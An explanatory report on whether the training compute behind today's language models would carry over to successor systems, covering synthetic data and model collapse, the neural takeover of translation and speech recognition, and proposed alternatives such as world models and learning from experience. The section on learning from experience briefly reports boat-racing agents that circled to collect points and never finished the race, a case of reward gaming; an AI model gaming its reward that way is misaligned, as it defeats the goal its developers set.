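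Their mathematics shows why accumulation helps, at least for simple linear models. If each generation's data replace the previous data, every round adds the same amount of error, so after ten rounds the error is ten times that of the first. If data accumulate, the second round adds only a quarter as much error as the first, the third a ninth, and so on. The total after ten rounds is about 1.55 times the first round's error, and never exceeds 1.65 times however many rounds follow.

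Synthetic data can still do harm when the error is bounded. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows, for another simple kind of model, that even 1% synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving performance. The two results are compatible because errors can stay bounded and still never fall below a certain level. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, but it also constructs cases outside its assumptions where collapse happens very quickly.

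Much of the dispute over model collapse is about what the term means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in the literature. In one experiment with image models, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said the models had avoided collapse because the error stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic predictions unrealistic, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

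Carrying compute over to a new method through synthetic data takes only one or a few generations of training on model output, and the developer can keep the human text. Developers also select what they train on, whereas the classic collapse experiments used unselected output. For example, a program that checks a mathematical answer adds information the model didn't have. Model collapse is therefore a weak objection to training a successor partly on synthetic text, but a stronger one to discarding the human text and relying on old models for everything, especially for rare knowledge.

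### Students that surpass their teachers

Experiments show that students can surpass their teachers, particularly when they also learn from something else. If they couldn't, synthetic data would help latecomers catch up but do little for the next frontier model. Roberts and colleagues' best large model beat its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. However, two-thirds of the student's data was ordinary web text, and it had 13 times as many weights as the rewriter.

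In the experiment with only 5 billion tokens of text, the student models consistently outperformed rewriters of their own size. The rewriters had little information beyond the original text, so presenting the same material in several forms seems to have helped, much as a pupil may learn more from a chapter and exercises than from rereading the chapter.

Busbridge and colleagues also found students that outperformed their teachers, and cases where a better teacher produced a worse student. They call the second effect the capacity gap, where the student can't imitate the stronger teacher well enough to benefit from it. Developers therefore can't assume that data from a model with more training compute will be more useful. Distillation never gave a lower loss than ordinary pretraining when both had enough data and compute.

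DeepSeek's distilled model scored below R1 on all four tests in the table, but it was much smaller and learned only by imitation. A successor with more capacity, and perhaps a different architecture, could first train on an old model's solutions and then improve through RL.

### Earlier models' output on the web

Even a developer who never generates data with an older model may benefit from some of the compute used to train it. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. It later found that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have indirectly acquired knowledge from those models.

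So models that seemed to discover reasoning through RL may have read examples of it. For this reason, DeepSeek also ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. It can't have learned from the output of later reasoning models, but it could have learned from the output of earlier chatbots.

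Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They ran detection software on a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for its errors, using older pages to estimate how often it wrongly flags human writing. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has since risen by 8.1 points a year.

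The 24% estimate counts pages rather than tokens and includes human writing that a model only edited, so a model trained on the web may get a different share of its data from older models. That share also depends on which sites the developer chooses, since the estimate was 11.6% for the best-connected sites and 27.5% for the least connected. Nobody has measured how much text from older models helps or harms a new one.

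A model trained on a large, unfiltered sample of today's web will almost certainly have learned from text written by earlier models. A developer can avoid most of this text by using only older pages, as Roberts and colleagues did when they limited their web data to pages archived before 2023. The resulting model would know nothing about later events, and the developer would also have to avoid using a newer model to choose the pages. An experiment measuring how much compute a true newcomer needs would have to accept both restrictions.

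## Historical cases: machine translation and speech recognition

Neural networks took over machine translation and speech recognition in the 2010s. In translation, the change was nearly a clean break. Google's 2016 neural system started from random weights and used none of its predecessor's trained parts. Speech recognition changed one part at a time, and for several years the new networks learned from labels that the old systems had produced. Developers in both fields now often start from a pretrained language model.

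### Phrase-based translation

*A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) announced a neural replacement for the phrase-based translation that Google Translate had used since its launch ten years earlier. A phrase-based system learns from parallel text, which consists of sentences paired with human translations. In *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003) built one from the proceedings of the European Parliament, which contain more than 20 million words in each of eleven languages.

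A program first works out which words in each pair of sentences correspond. It then collects all the short phrases that match and counts them. If the English phrase "there is" appears in 1,000 matches, and 600 of those are with the German phrase "es gibt", the system stores a probability of 0.6 for that pair in its phrase table. Matching phrases whole handles idioms that word-by-word translation gets wrong, such as "es gibt", which literally means "it gives".

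An n-gram language model then helps the system produce fluent English. It estimates the probability of each word from the few words before it, again by counting. If "there is" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of English text and "there is a" occurs 300 times, the model gives "a" a probability of about 0.3 after "there is". Training this model doesn't require translations, so it can use far more text. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), from a Google team, describes training on up to 2 trillion tokens, over a third as many as in Olmo 3's main training run, and storing up to 300 billion word sequences.

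To translate a sentence, the system splits it into phrases and looks for the English sentence *e* with the highest score:

score(*e*) = *p*(*e*) × ω^length × ∏ φ(*f*ᵢ | *e*ᵢ) *d*ᵢ

Here *p*(*e*) is the language model's probability for the whole sentence, and φ is the phrase table's probability for each foreign phrase *f*ᵢ given its English translation *e*ᵢ. The factor *d*ᵢ penalises unusual changes of word order, and ω, usually above 1, stops the output from becoming too short.

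Later systems gave each of these ingredients its own weight. *Large Scale Parallel Document Mining for Machine Translation* (Uszkoreit, Ponte and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google tuned the weights to get the highest BLEU score on a small set of sentences. BLEU scores a system's output from 0 to 100 by counting the word sequences it shares with a human translation.

### The neural systems of 2014 to 2016

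A sequence-to-sequence network replaces all these parts with one set of weights. Its encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and its decoder produces the translation one word at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next word. The decoder is a language model that can also use the source sentence. The network trains on parallel text by lowering its loss on the next word of the translation.

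At first, neural networks worked best as additions to phrase-based systems. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) describes a network that scored the entries of a phrase table, which raised a phrase-based system's BLEU score on English-to-French translation from 33.3 to about 34.5. On the same task, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) tested networks both alone and combined with the phrase-based system. A single network alone scored 30.6, below the phrase-based system, and five networks together scored 34.8. Using the five networks to rerank the phrase-based system's 1,000 best candidates for each sentence raised the score to 36.5.

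Two years later, the networks no longer needed this help. The University of Edinburgh entered purely neural systems in the 2016 round of WMT, an annual translation contest. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) report in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* that these systems won or tied for first place among the constrained systems in seven of the eight translation directions they entered.

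Google switched the same year. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers, whose weights all started as random numbers between −0.04 and 0.04. Training a basic English-to-French version on 36 million sentence pairs took about six days on 96 chips. It scored 38.95 BLEU on average, compared with 37.0 for the best phrase-based system.

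Google also tried reinforcement learning on top, with a reward similar to BLEU. For a group of eight networks, this raised the BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but human raters liked the translations no better (4.44 out of 6, compared with 4.46 before). Wu and colleagues therefore left it out of their tests on Google's own data. In those tests, people rated 500 sentences for each pair of languages, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for a perfect translation:

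| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |

The last column is the source of Google's widely repeated claim that the new system made about 60% fewer errors. The percentage is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed; raters didn't count errors. Campus Technology's *Google Translate Update Reduces Errors Up to 85 Percent* (2016) quotes a range of 55% to 85% from Google's announcement. The test used short, isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, so the improvement might have been smaller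 on longer documents. Still, the measured improvement was large and appeared in every translation direction.

### What survived in translation

| Part of the phrase-based approach | In Google's neural system |
|---|---|
| Word alignments | Discarded |
| Phrase tables | Discarded |
| n-gram language models | Discarded |
| Tuned weights | Discarded |
| Parallel text | Kept |
| Search for the best-scoring translation | Kept, with a new scoring formula |
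| Public test sets | Kept |
| BLEU and the program that calculates it | Kept |

Everything in the top half of the table came from training, and none of it was kept. Even the word alignments were dropped, although earlier neural systems had used a separate alignment model to handle rare words. The program for calculating BLEU came from Moses, a toolkit for building phrase-based systems. Google also took its method of splitting rare words into pieces from its speech recogniser for Japanese and Korean.

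Text in a single language, the kind once used to train n-gram models, also remained useful without the n-gram counts. Sennrich and colleagues had a model translate news articles back into the source language, then used the resulting pairs as extra training data for their networks.

Some of the compute used for older systems may have carried over through the parallel text they helped find. In 2010, Uszkoreit and colleagues used a phrase-based system to translate 2.5 billion web pages in six languages into English. They then looked for pairs of pages whose English versions shared unusual word sequences, which suggested that one page was a translation of the other. They used the original pages as new training data, rather than the rough machine translations. For German, the method increased the parallel text from 54 million words to about 3.8 billion.

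These rough translations probably took far more compute than training the phrase-based system had. Koehn and colleagues' 2003 program translated about 30 words a second. At that speed, translating 2.5 billion pages, at a guess of 400 words each, would have taken one processor over a thousand years. Google trained its neural system on company data 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public collections. If that data included text found by this method, the old system supplied some of the new system's training examples, though the new system used none of the old one's weights or translations. These examples don't seem to have been essential, because the neural system also beat the old one in the public English-to-French tests, where it trained on a much smaller collection.

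### Speech recognition before and after 2009

Older speech recognisers combined several models. They divided a recording into about 100 frames a second. A pronunciation dictionary broke each word into sounds, and each sound had a chain of states, usually for its beginning, middle and end. A hidden Markov model (HMM) gave the probability of staying in a state or moving to the next one, which let the system handle fast and slow speech. For each state, a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a sum of bell curves, estimated how likely that state was to produce the measurements in a frame. An n-gram language model then gave higher scores to plausible sequences of words.

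A sound changes with its neighbours, so large systems had thousands of states. One system for Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, had 9,304 states with 40 bell curves each. The training transcripts gave the words but not when each sound occurred. The system therefore started from a crude guess at the timing, fitted the bell curves, used them to improve the timing, and repeated these steps. This produced a trained model and an alignment, which assigned every frame of the recordings to a state.

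From 2009, researchers began to replace the GMM with a deep neural network and keep the rest. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, bring together results from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. A typical network in these hybrid systems took 11 neighbouring frames and gave a probability for each state. The HMM needed the reverse, the probability of the frame given the state, which the hybrid obtained up to a constant by a simple division:

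*p*(frame | state) ∝ *P*(state | frame) / *P*(state)

Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.3 and a particular vowel state 0.1. If silence makes up 30% of the training frames and the vowel state 1%, dividing each probability by that state's share of the frames gives 1 for silence and 10 for the vowel, so the vowel fits the frame ten times better. This conversion let the old system use the network's outputs.

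The network also needed the old system's alignment, because it was trained to predict the state that the GMM system had assigned to each frame. The compute used to train the old system therefore carried over through these labels. On Microsoft's Bing voice search, using a more accurate system to produce the alignment consistently led to a more accurate network.

The table gives word error rates, which are the wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. The Bing figures instead count sentences with any mistake.

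| Task | Hours of training data for the hybrid | GMM system | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test set | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Switchboard, second test set | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

On Google Voice Input, the GMM system did worse than the hybrid despite having much more training data. On Switchboard, a GMM system needed 2,000 hours of recordings and several extra processing steps to match a hybrid trained on 309 hours. The GMM still helped when combined with the hybrid, lowering the error rate on Voice Input to 11.8%, from 12.2% for the best hybrid alone.

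### Prerequisites that turned out to be temporary

In 2012, a newcomer building a hybrid speech system would have trained a GMM system first, because that was the established way to get an alignment. The formula for the share of compute that carries over gives a value close to 1 for that year. In *GMM-Free DNN Training*, Senior, Heigold and colleagues later reported that every hybrid system they knew of depended on an alignment that originally came from a GMM or, in some cases, from hand-made labels.

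They showed that a network could produce its own alignment. They had a network with random weights align about 25 recordings at a time, using the known order of the sounds in each transcript. That alignment was poor, but training on it helped the network align the next recordings slightly better. After training on 1,900 hours of speech, the network had a word error rate of 21.3%, compared with 16.4% for an identical network trained on the best existing alignment.

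Senior and colleagues then used the new alignment to train smaller networks that took neighbouring sounds into account. Their word error rates were 15.0% to 15.3%, compared with 14.3% for a similar network trained on the best existing alignment. Another round of alignment with a larger network reduced the error rate to 14.8%. The existing alignment therefore still helped a little, but it came from a large neural network, so the GMM behind it may have contributed little.

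Starting from a GMM could even be a disadvantage. Bacchiani, Senior and Heigold (2014), in *Asynchronous, online, GMM-free training of a context dependent acoustic model*, improved the alignment, the list of states and the network together. Their system made 16% fewer errors than one that started from an advanced GMM system, and 24% fewer than one that started from a simpler GMM system. *GMM-Free Flat Start Sequence-Discriminative DNN Training* (2016) called it "clearly a waste of resources" to train a GMM just to get an alignment.

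End-to-end systems removed the need for a separate alignment. According to *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026), they combine sound modelling, alignment and word search in one network. One common method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), has the network output a letter or a blank for every frame. The system then merges repeated letters and removes blanks, so "cc–aa–t" and "c–a–ttt" both become "cat". Training raises the total probability of all sequences that produce the right transcript, so nobody has to label which frames belong to which letter.

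| Part of the old speech recogniser | Hybrid systems | End-to-end systems |
|---|---|---|
| GMM | Replaced, but used to label training data | Not needed |
| HMM and its list of states | Kept | Not needed |
| Pronunciation dictionary | Kept | Not needed with letters as output |
| n-gram language model | Kept | Optional |
| Transcribed recordings | Kept | Kept |
| Test sets and word error rate | Kept | Kept |

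Speech recognition reached much the same result as translation, but over more steps. Looking only at 2012 would suggest that the new system depended on the old one, while comparing 2008 with the first end-to-end systems would suggest a reset. The GMM itself didn't change between those dates. Newcomers came to need less compute because researchers learned how to build systems without the GMM.

An early form of pretraining lost importance in a similar way. The first successful speech networks were trained one layer at a time to model unlabelled recordings, and then trained to recognise speech. Hinton and colleagues credit this method with reviving interest in deep networks, but concluded in retrospect that most of the gain came from other changes. On Switchboard, pretraining lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point. A careful choice of scale for the random starting weights reduced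 training time about as much as pretraining did.

This kind of pretraining has little in common with a language model's. It used few recordings, and adding more barely helped. On Bing voice search, increasing the unlabelled data from 24 hours to 48 raised sentence accuracy from 69.6% to 69.8%, whereas the same increase in labelled data raised it to 71.7%. Still, the episode shows that researchers can see a training stage as the key to a new method and find within a few years that they hardly need it.

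### Pretrained language models in both fields

Speech recognisers have since begun using general language models. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares three generations of recent systems. The first, represented by Wav2Vec2, converts sound directly into letters and has no language model. The second, OpenAI's Whisper, learned about language only from the transcripts of 680,000 hours of recordings. The third, which includes Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, Nvidia's Canary-Qwen and IBM's Granite-Speech, feeds sound into a pretrained language model.

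Third-generation systems usually have an encoder that turns the recording into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network that converts these into a form the language model can use. Developers can freeze the language model and train only the connecting network, or also adjust a few of the language model's weights. The speech encoder is usually pretrained too, so training compute carries over from both the encoder and the language model.

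Speech recognisers can benefit from inheriting a language model because it has seen many more names, technical terms and turns of phrase than they could learn from transcripts. At 150 words a minute (a guess), 680,000 hours of speech contain about 6 billion words, or roughly 8 billion tokens. Olmo 3's main training run used 5.5 trillion tokens, almost 700 times as many.

Developers can also replace the language model as better ones appear. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that has the same overall design as its predecessor, Fun-ASR, but uses a new language model, a mixture of experts from the Qwen family. The system also keeps a small CTC component that makes a first guess at the words. The language model uses this guess to write the final transcript.

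Building a speech recogniser on a pretrained language model doesn't guarantee better results. *Speech Encoder Fusion for LLM-based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that such systems often struggle to beat dedicated speech recognisers, partly because developers can't always train them on as much speech. In its experiments on Dutch, a language model that received both the sound and a dedicated recogniser's transcript clearly beat the dedicated systems. In English, adding the transcript only brought the language model level with them. The newer method did best with the older one's help, as in 2014, when neural networks chose among candidate translations from a phrase-based system.

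Translation has changed in the same direction. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the contest's restricted category allowed any public model with up to 20 billion weights, so teams could start from a pretrained language model even there. The organisers also gave general language models the test documents with plain instructions and no examples, and ranked their translations alongside the teams' entries. One team adapted a large language model to try to bring its Japanese up to the level of its strongest languages (*In2x at WMT25 Translation Task*, 2025).

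*HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) cites the findings of the 2024 machine translation contest, which the organisers subtitled "The LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet". They called the 2025 findings "Time to stop evaluating on easy test sets". Test sets can outlast several generations of models, but they too lose their value when systems get good enough.

Most of the compute behind these newer systems comes from training done outside their own fields. A translation system built on a general language model uses no weights from Google's 2016 network, which itself used none of the phrase tables. Translation researchers have therefore discarded their trained systems twice, the second time for a model trained mainly for other purposes. Speech recognition researchers have kept more of theirs, because a language model can't process sound without an encoder.

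### How little compute the old systems contained

Developers could readily discard the old systems because training them had taken so little compute. The table compares rough estimates of training compute based on the papers' descriptions.

| System | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Google's n-gram language model, 2007 | about 10¹³ additions, plus sorting and storage |
| Switchboard hybrid, before 2012 | about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
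| One of Sutskever and colleagues' networks, 2014 | about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Google's basic English-to-French network, 2016 | at most 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Olmo 3's main training run, 2025 | about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The first figure assumes that Google counted every sequence of up to five words in 2 trillion tokens. Even if sorting and storage took a thousand times as many operations as counting, the total would be about 0.5% of the compute for one network from 2014. The Switchboard figure assumes ten passes over 309 hours of speech with 45 million weights. The 2014 figure covers 7.5 passes over 652 million words. The upper limit for the 2016 network assumes that all 96 chips ran at top speed for six days.

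Even a perfect way to transfer Google's n-gram model into a neural network would have saved almost no compute, so Google's decision to start again is weak evidence of what a developer would do with a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

The old systems had taken a great deal of human work. Hinton and colleagues mention the huge amount of research that went into making GMMs fast and accurate, and Google had developed phrase-based translation for at least a decade. Neither field kept the old method for long once the new one was clearly better. This is some evidence that a field will replace a method despite past spending on it, whether on researchers or on compute.

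These two cases show that a field can lose nearly all its trained models and still improve quickly, as long as it keeps the data. Everything in a phrase table came from parallel text that Google still had, and the new network could relearn it in a few days. Today's developers also still have their text, but relearning everything in it would take much longer. Two cases can't show how often resets happen, especially since both are well known because the method changed. Both also involve the same kind of change, from statistics based largely on counting and fitting bell curves to neural networks.

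### Whether general pretraining is different

The best reason to expect a different outcome next time is that pretrained models are useful for many tasks. A German-to-English phrase table can't translate French or recognise speech, but one base model can help with all of these tasks, so many developers benefit from its training and have a reason to keep using it. They can also train the model further on new tasks, whereas a phrase table only stores entries for a system to look up.

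But n-gram language models were general too. They learned to predict the next word from ordinary text, as today's language models do in pretraining, and both translation and speech recognition systems used them. Google trained one on trillions of tokens and called it a large language model in 2007. Sutskever and colleagues and Google's own team left n-gram models out of their neural translation systems, even though these models were general and had been trained on a vast amount of text.

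N-gram models had no good way to pass on what they had learned. Their counts didn't fit into a neural network, and text generated from them soon stopped making sense, so a successor could gain little by training on it. Modern language models can write useful training data, so even a successor with a completely different design can learn from them. This ability is a qualitative difference, although it took a large increase in scale to produce. It makes another reset as complete as the one in translation less likely.

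A more efficient method might let a newcomer start from raw text and match the old model with far less compute, so most of today's training compute might not carry over.

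## Proposed successors to language models and what they would inherit

Several well-known researchers doubt that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence, and some have founded companies to build something else. Yann LeCun wants models that predict what will happen in the world but ignore unpredictable details. David Silver wants agents that learn by trial and error, without imitating people. Yuan Cao wants to combine language models with symbolic procedures, which manipulate concepts by explicit rules. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects somebody to discover a learning method like the brain's, and hopes this takes a long time.

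These four successors would inherit very different amounts from today's models. The table shows what each would probably inherit, leaving out know-how, which would help with all of them.

| Proposal | Old weights | Data, labels or judgments from old models | Existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's world models | Used for language in a prototype, not needed for video | Likely, for example captions | Useful |
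| Silver's learning from experience | None in the pure version | Possibly, as practice worlds and judges | Useful |
| Cao's symbolic hybrids | The whole language model | Likely | Useful |
| Byrnes's brain-like AI | None | Not needed | A handful would do |

### World models that predict representations

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks of a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). A model that predicts every pixel of a video has to guess details such as the position of each leaf on a tree. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), instead predicts a representation, which is a list of numbers that an encoder network computes from the video. The encoder can keep information about the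 path of a moving ball and omit the positions of the leaves.

For the largest video version, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to predict the representations of hidden parts of video clips. Such a network can make perfect predictions without learning anything about the videos if the encoder gives every video the same numbers. To prevent this, the researchers took the targets from a second encoder whose weights are a running average of the first one's.

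The V-JEPA 2 encoder has about a billion weights and learned from more than a million hours of internet video without any text, so it was not built from a language model's weights. An older vision model probably helped choose the videos, though. The researchers computed a representation of each scene in a huge YouTube collection and kept the scenes that resembled those in smaller, cleaner datasets. Choosing videos this way raised the average test score by 1.4 points.

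Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of the arm's movements. They give the robot a picture of the goal. The system predicts the results of many possible movements, makes the one whose predicted result is closest to the picture, and plans again. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates the actions of human operators, in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each.

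| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Octo trained on more than a million robot recordings before the researchers fine-tuned it, while the new predictor trained on only 23,000. Training on ordinary video therefore seems to have replaced a lot of robot data. But the two systems choose actions differently, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from the video encoder. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked, and they supplied pictures of the intermediate steps for the pick-and-place tasks.

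A third robot system inherited even more pretraining from Nvidia's video generator Cosmos, which had trained on 20 million hours of video, about twenty times as much as V-JEPA 2. The system reached the right position 80% of the time but handled objects less well, and it needed four minutes to plan each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. Nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before, so a team with more practice might get better results. Still, the kind of pretraining seems to matter here as well as the amount.

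JEPA systems use language models when they have to handle words. Assran and colleagues connected their encoder to a language model and got the best results at the time, among systems with about 8 billion weights, on several tests of answering questions about videos. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) went further and replaced next-token prediction. Its model takes a video and a question and predicts a representation of the answer. For example, "the lamp turns off" and "the room gets dark" can both answer the question of what happens when a light switch goes down. They share few words but can have almost the same representation, so the model can learn what the answer means without also learning every way to phrase it.

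All three networks that Chen and colleagues used to train VL-JEPA came from earlier models. V-JEPA 2 supplied the vision encoder. Eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, became the predictor. EmbeddingGemma, a text model from Google, supplied the representations of the answers. Without training on the specific tests, VL-JEPA averaged 52.5% on eight video classification tasks, compared with 44.7% for the best of the older models. It was trained on about 3 billion examples, while that older model was trained on 86 billion. The 3 billion figure excludes the data its three networks had already been trained on.

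Chen and colleagues also trained VL-JEPA and an ordinary next-token model on the same data with the same vision encoder. After 15 million examples, VL-JEPA's top five choices included the correct class 41.0% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the next-token model. Both models started from Llama weights, so the result is evidence for the new objective but doesn't show whether it would work without a pretrained language model.

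Another of their experiments comes closer to that question. In a shorter training run, they gave the predictor random weights instead of Llama's:

| Change | Classification | Retrieval | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights instead of Llama's | +0.8 | +0.2 | −1.9 |
| No earlier training on captions | −21.7 | −17.3 | −3.6 |

Each number is a change in percentage points. Llama's weights made little difference to matching videos with descriptions and helped modestly with answering questions. Training on captions mattered far more. The carry-over from Llama's weights looks small in this system, although the text encoder was still pretrained in this test. In separate runs, larger pretrained text encoders raised classification scores, sometimes by ten points or more, so some of what JEPA needs from language may come from the text encoder. Chen and colleagues also chose questions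 that depend more on seeing than on knowledge or reasoning, so a language model's training should matter less for them.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants to take this approach further. It raised $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The company says in *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) that generative methods work well for language, but that much of what sensors record is unpredictable. In a job posting quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), it promises "new architectures", which would make old weights harder to reuse. AMI Labs could still use a language model for the parts that read and write.

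Past compute helps world models less when they are limited by data. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), from the news site Transformer, quotes the head of the world-model company Odyssey comparing today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. These models need much more data, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks, and some companies pay people to wear cameras while they cook or do laundry. A language model could caption the videos but can't produce the footage. A video generator could, but any errors in its physics would end up in the training data.

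### Learning from experience

David Silver led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaZero. He had studied under Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders. In April 2026, he raised more than $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which had no product. According to Transformer, he is betting on agents that become superhuman through experience and play, without imitating human data.

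An agent of this kind has to learn which of its actions were good even when the reward comes much later. Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method for this in the 1980s, called temporal difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate *V* of the future reward from each situation, and after every step it calculates

error = reward + *V*(new situation) − *V*(old situation)

Suppose an agent expected 10 points, then made a move that earned 1 point and led to a situation where it expects 12 more. The error is 1 + 12 − 10 = 3, so the first estimate was too low and the agent should raise it. The agent can learn this before the task ends and without anyone showing it the right move.

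In its pure form, this proposal is a clean break, because the agent starts from random weights and never trains on human text. But it still needs an environment to practise in and a way to tell whether it succeeded, and old models could provide both.

Google's Genie 3, for example, generates interactive worlds from text descriptions. An agent trained in these worlds would benefit from the compute used to train Genie 3, even if the two shared no weights. According to Transformer, agents can spend only a few minutes in the worlds and can do little more than walk and jump, so the worlds are still of limited use for training. Developers could also use a language model to judge work that no simple program can check. The agent would then inherit the language model's standards for good work, much as a model trained with RLHF inherits its reward model's standards.

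Rewards are easy to get wrong. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game learned to circle around collecting points and never finished the race. Unlike an agent with random weights, a pretrained model has at least learned from a lot of text about what people want, so developers have a practical reason to keep an old model available even if the new agent learns nothing directly from text.

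AlphaZero is the best evidence for Silver's approach, but Ineffable Intelligence would have to show that the same kind of learning works without a board game's exact rules and clear winner. An agent that has to speak English would also need contact with English speakers or their writing, and it could practise most conveniently with a language model.

### Language models joined to symbolic procedures

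Early AI researchers wrote down experts' knowledge as rules and had programs reason with them. These systems were easy to inspect, but failed whenever experts couldn't put what they knew into words. Cao, formerly of DeepMind, thinks the early researchers were right to give machines explicit concepts. In his view, a trained language model covers a lot but always has gaps, because its weights are fixed and it can only recombine what it has already stored. His company, Unreasonable Labs, wants to add a graph of concepts and the links between them, which the system could keep changing after training.

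This proposal would inherit the most because it keeps the language model in the system. A newcomer would first have to obtain a language model, so nearly all of the old compute could carry over. The exception would be if a symbolic part took over enough of the work, such as storing facts, that a much smaller language model could do the rest. A newcomer could then train the smaller model and would not need the compute that went into the large one.

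There is little published evidence for Cao's version. In one demonstration, Unreasonable Labs says, an engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system produced a successful design, a lattice of overlapping scales like those on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor then gave the problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got a similar design. Scientists had been publishing on lattices like this for decades, so the demonstration doesn't show that the symbolic part contributed anything new.

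A simpler kind of hybrid already works well in mathematics. A language model writes the entire proof, and a program with no trained weights checks every step. If successors look like this, they will be one more addition to a pretrained model.

### Byrnes's case for a low-compute method

Byrnes's proposal would inherit the least. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that the human cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that begins with random connections. People use the same brain design to see, speak, do science and run companies, although evolution can't have prepared it for most of this. That design also has to fit into a fairly small genome. Byrnes concludes that there is a reasonably simple learning method that researchers haven't found, and that language models use a different, inferior one.

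*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) bases its compute estimate on how much work the brain does. It uses a range from a report by Joe Carlsmith, in which the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between nerve cells), each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second, and Byrnes thinks the true number is below 10¹⁴. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Byrnes considers 1 enough, so he estimates that the brain does at most about 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, roughly what a high-end gaming chip could do in 2023.

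He suspects that even this is much too high, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a program could carry out the brain's algorithm without imitating its cells. Similarly, a laptop needs vastly fewer operations to multiply two numbers than to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them.

If the brain does 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, twenty years of its activity comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Byrnes guesses that training the new method would take a thousandth of the compute language models were using in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so by that guess the new method would need around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten modern data-centre chips running at top speed could do more than half of that in two weeks.

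If he is right, past pretraining hardly matters. An old model can't save its owner more compute than a newcomer would need, so the savings would be at most 2 × 10²² FLOP. That limit is 0.02% of the training compute for a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP, and 2% for Olmo 3, which took less.

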